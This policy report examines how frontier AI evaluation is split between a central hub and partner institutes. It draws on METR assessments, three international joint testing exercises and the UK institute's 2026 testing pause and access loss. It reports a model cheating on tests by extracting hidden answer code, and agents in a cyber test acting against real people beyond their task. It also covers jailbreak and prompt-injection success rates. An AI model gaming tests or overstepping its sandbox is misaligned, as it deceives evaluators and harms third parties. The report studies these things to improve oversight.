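# Dividing frontier AI evaluation between a central hub and its partners

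## What evaluating a frontier model involves and what a network has to divide

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that develop frontier models evaluate them, and national institutes and independent organisations increasingly do too, often before the public can use the model. A company that tests its own product gains from a good result. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, counts this conflict of interest among the main difficulties of the field.

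Few outside bodies have the staff, computing power, secret knowledge and language skills to do a full evaluation alone, so they work in networks. A network has to decide which tasks go to its hub, the central body that acts for all members, and which go to its partners, the other members that do evaluation work. The best choice may well differ from task to task, because each stage of an evaluation needs different resources.

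### One evaluation from start to finish

In 2026, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent evaluator, tested Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, three successive versions of one Anthropic model. It chose to examine the risk that AI could dramatically speed up AI research. Choosing a risk means working out how a capability could lead to harm, then turning that account into questions the evaluator can test. For Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, METR (2026) asked whether using the model now would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not assess the model's alignment or Anthropic's compliance with its own thresholds.

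This stage needs almost no computing power, but it requires local knowledge and knowledge of threats, some of it classified. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), national institutes have agreed that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures. Evaluators need someone who knows the language to notice these differences.

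Evaluators also need a supply of suitable tasks. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. To do so by testing alone, it would have had to develop more hard tasks. Writing tasks takes expert labour, and the tasks become less useful as models improve. Publishing them also makes them less useful, because public questions can enter the training data of later models, a problem that evaluators call contamination. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argued that evaluators can reduce this risk substantially only by withholding a large proportion of the questions. Other tasks need to be kept secret because a test of whether a model can help with a weapon may contain instructions for the weapon.

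The tester then needs access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time. An evaluator with black-box access can send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word the model produces. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and let it see the model's written reasoning (METR, 2026). The UK institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

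Access uses up the developer's trust. A leak could expose trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and company staff have to oversee the work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that the evaluator also has secrets to guard, because a developer who sees the held-out questions could spoil the test. Access can also end, as it did in 2026 when the UK institute lost access to models and paused testing.

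Once the tester has access to the model, the next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get the model to perform as well as it can on a test. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which can be falsely reassuring. The developer often knows best how to avoid this. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a guide to setting up its own test harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records what it does. Elicitation takes skilled labour and computing power, and some of the work must be redone for each model.

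The cost of running an evaluation grows with the number of tasks, attempts and settings. For example, 38 tasks with five attempts at each under three settings require 570 runs, and a hard task can take a model hours. Developers have provided METR with both access and tokens, the units of text by which they meter use, so an independent evaluator may depend on the company it is testing to cover even the running costs.

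Scoring takes judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its measured ability therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts, work that requires close reading of what the model did. Evaluators save labour with an automated judge, an AI model that scores another model's output. But a judge can err consistently in one direction, for instance when it counts refusals, so people have to check a sample. They must be able to read the language of the answers, and the national institutes' joint testing exercises bear directly on this.

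A score still needs interpreting. In ISED's worked example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, the range to expect if the test used other, similar questions. A rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because if each model answered a separate set of 100 questions, the four-point gap would be smaller than its standard error of about five points.

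The statistics in an evaluation take less effort than the interpretation. For Mythos 5.1, METR used its own tests only as a complement and relied primarily on background trends and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Its interpretation therefore drew on private knowledge that an outsider could hardly have reproduced in ten days.

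Publishing results also requires trust and reduces the evaluator's independence somewhat. METR drafted the Mythos 5.1 summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording. OpenAI kept tighter control, requiring its communications and legal team to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators also have to decide what each audience may see. For example, they can share a method for bypassing safeguards with the developer or a government institute when publishing it would be reckless.

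Evaluators also have to retest a model when it changes, and each retest needs fresh access, more computing power and often new tasks. METR published its Mythos 5.1 summary on 1 September 2026, and its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September. METR (2026) judged that snapshot a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. It published its summary of these observations on 9 November, after a fuller assessment that drew on much more inside information. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

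### Who the members are

A government institute can hold classified information and keep its distance from developers. It also costs public money, and an institute that does everything itself does little to help other evaluators grow. Independent evaluators have more freedom to try experimental methods, but one that depends on contracts from the companies it tests has a reason to please them. Universities can supply virologists, linguists and statisticians whom no institute could keep on its payroll. Universities tend to lack computing power, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies provide it along with funding.

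Only government bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or simply the International Network). Its ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the Republic of Korea, Australia and Kenya, the only African member, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The idea dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement there but did not become initial members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The members established the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's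 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The International Network exists to agree on methods of measurement. Members exchange knowledge, meet for technical workshops and write guidance for evaluators, beginning with NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The coordinator's announced role is to help shape this effort, which is a much smaller job than testing models for everyone. Members also have their own aims. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American member, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation aims, among other things, to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

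### Four measures

Four measures can be used to compare networks as different as a group of AI institutes and a set of wheat trials. One is coordination cost, the time and money that members spend on agreeing, reporting and aligning rather than on the work itself. A secretariat's budget shows part of it. The rest is the working time scientists spend attending meetings and filling in forms, which few organisations count.

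Duplicated effort means doing the same work twice without learning anything more. Uneven quality means that members would reach different answers about the same model because some test less well than others. Uneven quality is a risk in AI evaluation because, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

Capture occurs when a funder, a dominant member or an evaluated company steers the network towards its own interest, which it can do without a veto. For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave up any right to approve the industry-wide publication, but each could still leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked the direction of the work could have shaped the report by leaving, without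 readers knowing.

Duplicated effort is easy to confuse with replication, in which someone else tests the same question again to catch errors. One way to tell them apart is whether a disagreement between the two results would be informative. If two institutes each write software to connect the same model to the same public benchmark, the second copy mostly wastes a programmer's month. If they each try to elicit a dangerous ability by their own methods and only one succeeds, they learn that the other's method missed an ability the model has.

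Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. Two evaluators whose errors are independent will both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second borrows the first one's prompts, harness and judge, they will tend to fail together, and the chance that both miss it stays close to 20%. Real pairs fall somewhere between, since they share public tools and face the same limits on access. Both evaluators also need to test the same model, and Charnock and colleagues note that replication depends on continued access to a version after the developer has replaced it. A network that drops every repeated test to save money will probably lose some of its best checks.

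### Why hubs arise and what they cost

If ten members all deal with one another directly, they maintain 45 links, or n(n − 1)/2 for n members. If one of the ten acts as a hub and the others go through it, they need only nine links, or n − 1. An eleventh member adds ten links to the first arrangement and one to the second.

A hub would also reduce the number of access agreements. METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If each of ten institutes negotiated with each of those five, they would need 50 agreements. If one of the ten acted as the hub, it would need five agreements with the developers and nine with its partners, 14 in all. Thurnherr and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which public bodies negotiate model access on behalf of independent evaluators.

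Counting links overstates the hub's advantage a little, because many pairs never need to talk, and a formal link to a body that serves everyone may cost more than an informal one between two institutes with a shared problem. If ten members are all in contact with each other, they need 45 direct links, or nine through a hub, so the hub saves money only while one of its links costs less than five direct ones. The hub also takes on a larger share of the work, since each partner drops from nine links to one while the hub still maintains nine.

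A hub makes its partners dependent on it. If one of ten members leaves a network where every pair is linked, the remaining nine keep 36 of the 45 links. When all links run through a hub, losing the hub leaves the partners with none. Thurnherr and colleagues warn of this when they describe public institutes as a potential "single point of failure" if their budgets shrink. A hub can also do damage while it is running well. A fault in a harness it supplies will affect every partner's results, and a company or government that influences the hub can also influence what every partner tests.

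### What farm and health research can contribute

The International Network is two years old, too new to have much of a record on any of the four measures. Consortia in agricultural and health research have been dividing work between a centre and its partners for decades. Like the Network, they need comparable results from scattered sites with local knowledge, and they answer to funders with their own priorities. Thurnherr and colleagues have already borrowed from other industries in this way, drawing on nine auditing case studies by Stein and others. In those studies, public bodies took a larger part in high-risk areas with sensitive information, but the studies also suggested that too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient.

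One obvious limit of the comparison is speed. A wheat variety stays much the same from one season to the next, so a network can spend a year agreeing on a protocol and still measure the same plant. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to 5.2 between June and November. A committee procedure that works well for wheat breeders could deliver an AI test after the model has been replaced.

AI evaluators also have less control over what they test. A breeder can post seed to a partner, and a hospital laboratory can take its own swab, but most frontier models stay on the developer's servers, and the developer sets the terms of access (models that anyone can download are the exception). An agricultural hub can build its position on material it owns and distributes, while an AI hub may depend on a company's goodwill. Capture by the developers it evaluates is therefore probably a greater danger than the record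 of the older consortia would suggest.

Some AI test material is also dangerous. A hub cannot send questions about building a pathogen to every partner as it would a field protocol. Influenza laboratories are a closer comparison than wheat trials, since they have to share dangerous samples. But copying a text file, unlike growing a virus, doesn't require a laboratory, and nobody can recall the copies.

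## Three joint testing exercises by national AI institutes

Members of the International Network have tested models together in three published exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They mainly aimed to learn how to test, and the models' scores were secondary. Each time, two or three institutes acted as the hub while others translated, annotated or ran their own tests. The exercises are probably the most direct evidence available on how AI evaluators divide the work of an evaluation.

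### From a pilot to ten languages

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of these, a knowledge test called MMMLU, in 14 languages, and the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that other members gave "input" to the pilot, but that the pilot's report named only the three leads. The paper found no documented African role in analysing the Yoruba and Swahili results.

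The February 2025 exercise had two strands. The UK led one on cybersecurity, for which France supplied an in-house benchmark. Singapore and Japan led the other, on whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. A full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

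Singapore chose the settings, ran both models in all ten languages on its open-source platform, Moonshot, and wrote the annotation guide. A third model judged the responses, and annotators then checked its judgments. Canada covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu; Australia covered Mandarin; Singapore covered Malay; and France, Japan, Kenya and Korea each covered a language of their own. The results come from a single run per language. Singapore had first done three runs in English and two in Japanese, and judged them consistent enough to rely on one.

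On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and were weakest on jailbreaks. Jailbreaking prompts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English.

Native speakers caught problems that Singapore could hardly have seen from its own platform. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means only "copy", so the model was answering a more innocent request. In Farsi, a model refused to reveal defence ministry secrets but then recommended sending such information through messaging apps like Telegram, and the automated judge passed the response. Canada's Cantonese annotator noticed that a prompt meant to test copyright violation asked about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright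 in Canada.

Dividing the translation work among members also had drawbacks. Canada translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, none of them jailbreaks, so the figures for those two languages leave out the hardest category. The Telugu prompts were translated from English versions of Japanese originals, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second. Members may also have duplicated some work. Japan reported translating AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety dataset, into ten languages, while Canada reported translating the same dataset into Cantonese and Farsi.

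### Testing agents

By July 2025 the institutes had moved on to testing agents, which are models that plan, call software tools and carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both.

The fraud and leakage strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was added, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. The agents were a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one. Each attempted every task once in each language, for a total of 2,808 attempts (156 × 9 × 2). Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent would read, and some looked innocent but were easy to handle unsafely.

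Singapore again ran the main tests and wrote the annotation guide. France and Kenya contributed new tasks and tools, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English annotations. Members did the translation and annotation for the other languages, with Singapore taking Hindi. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. In one, the agent was asked to pose as customer service at Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu.

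The closed model passed about 46% of tasks on average across languages and the open one about 23%. These pass rates are hard to interpret because an agent also failed if it misused its tools on a harmless task. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended that way. An agent could also appear safe because it was incompetent. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than their overall Farsi results would suggest, and Canada's annotators concluded that the agents were worse at following injected Farsi text and using translated tools. The annotators expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

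Translating tools proved harder than translating prompts, because a name in a task has to match the name in the code. Some agents turned Telugu names back into English script, so the tool found no match. Seah and colleagues mention extensive discussions about which parts of the code to translate. Neither team counted the hours spent, but the list of contributors grew from 46 names in February to 70 in July, which suggests coordination was not getting easier.

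In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode. In both benchmarks, the agent must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. The institutes first ran a common baseline with ten attempts per task to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each then varied different settings. Canada, Kenya and Korea helped to analyse the results.

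The choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting the institutes varied. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt gained almost nothing, and going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made more difference. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F was less sensitive. The summary of findings by Seah and colleagues wrongly names Model F as the more sensitive one, and UK AISI repeated the mistake.

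Reading the logs revealed faults in the tests. One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the test environment could not reach a file on the internet, and both agents failed every time. These errors were already in the benchmark that all three institutes used.

### How far automated judges agreed with people

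The table shows the share of cases in which an automated judge and a human annotator disagreed. Vij and colleagues used one judge in February. Seah and colleagues used two in July, a large closed model (Judge C) and a smaller open one (Judge D). Where a July cell has two numbers, the first is for fraud and the second for leaks of sensitive information. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

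| Language | February 2025 | July 2025, Judge C | July 2025, Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% or less | 12% / 20% | 16% / 34% |
| French | 8.3% | 10% / 20% | 14% / 34% |
| Korean | 6.7% | 9% / 25% | 16% / 28% |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 22% overall | 27% overall |
| Hindi | – | 27% / 25% | 44% / 52% |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | 30% / 45% | 38% / 45% |
| Telugu | 15.0% | 35–40% overall | 35–40% overall |
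| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | 34% / 52% | 45% / 65% |
| Japanese | 18.9% | – | – |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | – | – |
| Malay | 5% or less | – | – |

By UK AISI's figures, the July judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time across languages. Seah and colleagues report ranges of 15–36% for Judge C and 23–41% for Judge D, but Australia's Mandarin figures in the same publication are well above these. The institutes may have counted differently, even though they shared a guide and a calculator. The headline rates exclude cases that annotators marked as impossible to assess, whereas Australia cited such cases as part of the reason for its high leakage figures.

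The raw rate of agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Japan published a full breakdown for 400 Japanese responses from one of the February models. The judge and the annotators agreed on whether a response was acceptable in 360 cases (90%), but the judge caught only 41 of the 81 responses that the annotators found unacceptable. For the other model, they agreed in 95% of cases, and the judge caught 11 of 30. The judge never rejected a response that the annotators had accepted, so its rejections were reliable. But an institute that relied on its approvals would have missed more than half of the unacceptable responses (59 of 111).

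In February the usual cause was a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. The judge often accepted these responses. In Farsi, the judge also missed refusals that didn't come at the very start. The models often explained themselves before declining, and Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal impolite.

Judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators, but both July judges were stricter in Mandarin. In Japan's analysis of one judge, the gap was much larger on leakage tasks with hidden instructions. The annotators passed the better agent on 84% of these tasks in English and 76% in Japanese, while the judge passed it on 28% in both. Since the error changes direction between languages and kinds of task, a network cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

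The February figures probably also make the judge look more reliable than it was. According to Japan's team, annotators could see the automated verdicts while they worked, and people who can see an answer are more likely to agree with it. In July, Singapore kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet. Some of the increase in disagreement may come from that change, though the tasks were also harder and the judges were different models. Today's models are far more capable than the judges of 2025, so the percentages are out of date.

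### The same test in different hands

Two members repeated Singapore's tests in February. Japan ran the Japanese prompts and Australia the Mandarin ones, with the same test settings but a slightly different inference environment (the software and hardware that run the model). This was the most direct check on whether a result depends on who produces it, but Vij and colleagues don't report how the repeat results compared with Singapore's.

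In July, members mostly varied the test setup deliberately. Korea ran the closed agent five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that temperature had no significant effect on the agent's safety. It also found that larger models usually passed more tasks, with one exception it could not explain. France tried another model and rewrote the judge's prompt, because the original made the judge work out each task's type, which the institutes already knew.

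The clearest differences came from the annotators who judged the output. Singapore ran the English tasks once, and Japan and Australia each published pass rates for that run. Both reported 84% for the better agent on leakage tasks with hidden instructions. For the weaker agent on innocent tasks, Japan reported 28% and Australia 12%. There were only 25 such tasks, so four different verdicts could produce the gap. Australia attributed its low figure mainly to failed tool calls, some of which another annotator might have marked as impossible to assess.

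The same problem had appeared on a smaller scale in the February exercise. French and English annotators read two similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought the detail was enough to act on. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and a reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in what the models had written, but the remainder, less than a fifth, may have come from the annotators.

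These repeats were useful because they showed that the rules for marking a failure were ambiguous. Singapore could not easily have learned that by annotating everything itself.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues used the three exercises to study power rather than accuracy. They split control over an evaluation into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what is tested, how it is scored and how results are interpreted. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, funds, data and model access the test depends on. Within design authority, they also distinguish setting the rules from contributing tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules.

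Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations:

- **Constrained independence:** the evaluator holds design authority and at least part of the infrastructure authority, but lacks the resources to expand or continue the work.
- **Dependent innovation:** the evaluator designs the test but relies on others for the means to run it.
- **Execution without design:** the evaluator runs tests that others designed.
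- **Extractive collaboration:** others control the infrastructure and all or most of the design, and the participant supplies labour, data or limited design work.

Adan and colleagues first applied the scheme to 12 African evaluation projects. Projects with design authority alone reached partial independence at most. Only two projects reached a high level, and both also controlled their infrastructure. One of them, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, needed only about 20 hours of grant-funded time on high-end graphics processors, so this kind of control can be cheap. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the result is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

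They then recorded every member's role in each joint exercise, which gave 29 records: ten for the pilot, ten for the February exercise and nine for the July exercise.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Gave input on analysis | Did not take part |
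| Japan | Not documented | Co-led, ran models | Translated and annotated |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not documented | Supplied a benchmark, annotated | Ran models, added tasks |
| Korea | Not documented | Translated and annotated | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Gave input on analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Translated and annotated | Translated, annotated, analysed |
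| Kenya | Not documented | Annotated | Added tasks, annotated, analysed |

The leads also ran the models in every exercise. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs. Kenya's part in the design grew from annotating Kiswahili responses in February to building tasks and tools in July, but Singapore ran those tasks and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Adan and colleagues class Kenya's role in both exercises as extractive collaboration. That category also includes a Barcelona study for which hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans but did no design or analysis. Kenya's task-writers had more say than those hospitals, so the label seems too coarse for their July work.

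The United States remained a member of the Network after the pilot, but it seems to have had at most a small part in the February exercise and none in the July one. Sources differ on February. Adan and colleagues record American input on the cybersecurity analysis but rate the evidence for it as low, while *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list the United States among the members taking part. Neither Seah and colleagues nor UK AISI lists it as a participant in July, although the institutes used a version of Cybench that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had built. Adan and colleagues had found no later published exercise by October 2026.

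### Specialisation or dependence

The pattern could simply reflect sensible specialisation. If one institute runs all the models, every language gets the same settings and the same software doesn't have to be installed nine times. A lack of resources can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is a rich country and contributed nine people to the July exercise, yet ran no models. Roles also changed between exercises. Japan ran models in February but has no documented runs in July, while the reverse is true of France, Korea and the EU AI Office. The partners also had some influence over the rules. Their discussions in February led to a new label for responses that nobody could assess, and Singapore separated the judges' verdicts from the annotation sheet in July because of feedback on the previous round.

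The exercises also provide evidence of dependence. Of the four non-lead members that contributed substantially to the design in July, only Kenya ran no models. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the data and tools. Under that arrangement, Kenya supplies the material but can't continue the work alone, which resembles Indonesia's complaint about the influenza viruses it shared with foreign laboratories. Canada worked under someone else's rules. Its Cantonese annotator read a response that explained how to make fake-news videos of a public figure, with a disclaimer attached. The annotator marked it acceptable, as the guidelines required, but found the definition questionable.

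The records do not show which reading is right. They come from published documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's and may leave out some roles entirely. Seven of the 29 records are blank because the pilot's report named only its leads. The coding also omits Canada's work on Telugu in both later exercises. Most importantly, the documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose not to run models, lacked the means or were never offered the chance. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to interview participants.

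One of their arguments for dependence looks weak. They note that the automated judges in July were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they link this to how little control the speakers' institutes had. But Singapore, which had the most control, handled Hindi. Australia ran models in both later exercises, and its figures for Mandarin are the worst in the table. In February the judge did worst in Japanese, the language of a co-lead, and disagreed with Kenya's annotators at most 5% of the time. The amount of training data in a language and the quality of the institutes' task translations probably matter more than who runs the platform.

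The two readings are also compatible. Kenya may have been happy to write tasks for Singapore to run, and that may have been the best use of everyone's time in July 2025. If the same split continues in later exercises, however, only Singapore gains experience in running agents, and Kenya's evaluations stop whenever Singapore's platform does. A practical test is whether a partner could repeat the work without the hub. A partner with enough computing power could probably repeat February's multilingual strand, because the prompts are public and anyone can download both models. The July strand on fraud and leakage used closed models as an agent and as a judge, so even Singapore could repeat it exactly only if the developers kept those versions available.

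## The UK institute's loss of model access and its testing pause in 2026

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has called AISI, the UK institute that helped lead the joint exercises, the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In the summer of 2026, AISI stopped its most dangerous tests after an accident of its own. During the pause, the White House asked two American companies to withhold their new models from AISI. For part of September, AISI, the best-equipped member of the International Network, was short of both safe test facilities and models to test.

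### The pause

AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, that agents in a cybersecurity test had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them. It had made the changes by 1 October and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), though some security work remained unfinished. Anthropic released new models twice during those two months, on 1 and 22 September. An evaluator that pauses testing to make such changes can easily miss the whole period in which a developer would let it test a model before release.

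One of the three changes was tighter control of internet access. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. Cutting the connection makes a test safer but less realistic, since an agent that cannot look up a known flaw or download a tool may seem less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands. An evaluator can allow some connections and block the rest, but someone who understands both the test and the network has to decide which ones to allow.

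AISI also began monitoring evaluations as they run. The institutes in the joint exercises read their logs afterwards, which can reveal a broken task but is too late to stop an agent. Round-the-clock monitoring covers 168 hours a week, so it requires more than four full-time staff working 40 hours each, not counting leave. Software can do most of the monitoring, but a person still has to respond to alarms. AISI's security team contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it. A partner with six evaluators and no security staff would probably have taken longer.

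The last change was to reconsider how the tests and their surroundings are designed. Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes free software for building sandboxes, which saves a small partner a lot of programming. But AISI had released the toolkit before the incident, so writing it did not protect the institute from an accident.

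### What secure testing costs a small partner

Several AISI teams worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. Institutes in other countries may be able to call on a similar agency. A university group or a non-profit usually can't, so it would have to compete with the companies it tests to hire people with cybersecurity skills.

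Most of this spending is a fixed cost, so each evaluation costs more when an organisation runs fewer of them. As an invented example, suppose a secure environment and the people to watch it cost £1 million a year. An institute that runs 50 evaluations a year pays £20,000 for each, while a partner that runs two pays £500,000. Any large fixed cost has this effect, which gives a network a good reason to run its dangerous tests in one place.

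Running costs have risen too. Some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), and a fixed budget can make newer models look less capable than they are. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where uncertainty is high. This saves computing power, but a partner still needs enough for the tests that run long.

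Testing also requires time with the model. Some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a model where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. If a partner has five days and spends the first three setting up a secure environment, it has two left for the test, so it has to build and staff that environment before it knows which models it will get.

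### The White House request

The American government was already restricting access to new models before it turned its attention to British testers. In June 2026 it imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users, Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By July it was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNBC's sources, cited by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the scheme voluntary.

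Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. Kelly reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing of one of its models, and that similar American organisations did get access. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners.

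AISI still had access to the underlying model through Fable 5.1, which anyone can use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The safeguards on Mythos are designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable may refuse the requests that would show how dangerous the model could be, so it is useful for testing safeguards but poorly suited to measuring what the model can do without them.

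On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises press reports that AISI would not get access to these models either.

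Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case of a model that AISI lost access to. Stan reports that Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request, but Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so what it withheld is less certain.

A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with AISI having tested every earlier Anthropic model before release. The policy may have been new in September, or the government may have started enforcing an older one. In either case, AISI had little warning. It went from routine access to none between one version of Mythos and the next.

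The White House dropped the request in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The Straits Times carried the story as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. The reversal permits the companies to share their models but doesn't require them to.

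### The American security argument

The White House wanted US systems to be secure before the models went to partners, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This aim is reasonable because a model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in the software that runs American hospitals and power stations. If American agencies get the model first, they can repair some of those flaws before more people can exploit them.

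Every outside tester also adds a way for a model, or knowledge about it, to leak. RUSI, a London defence think tank, found that even limited access can help an attacker map a system, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Access that lets someone alter a model's internals is much more dangerous, because an attacker could corrupt the model without being detected. RUSI also found no standard procedure for revoking access, so evaluators may keep access they no longer need. AISI's own accident makes this worry more credible, although the official's stated reason was about American systems rather than British security.

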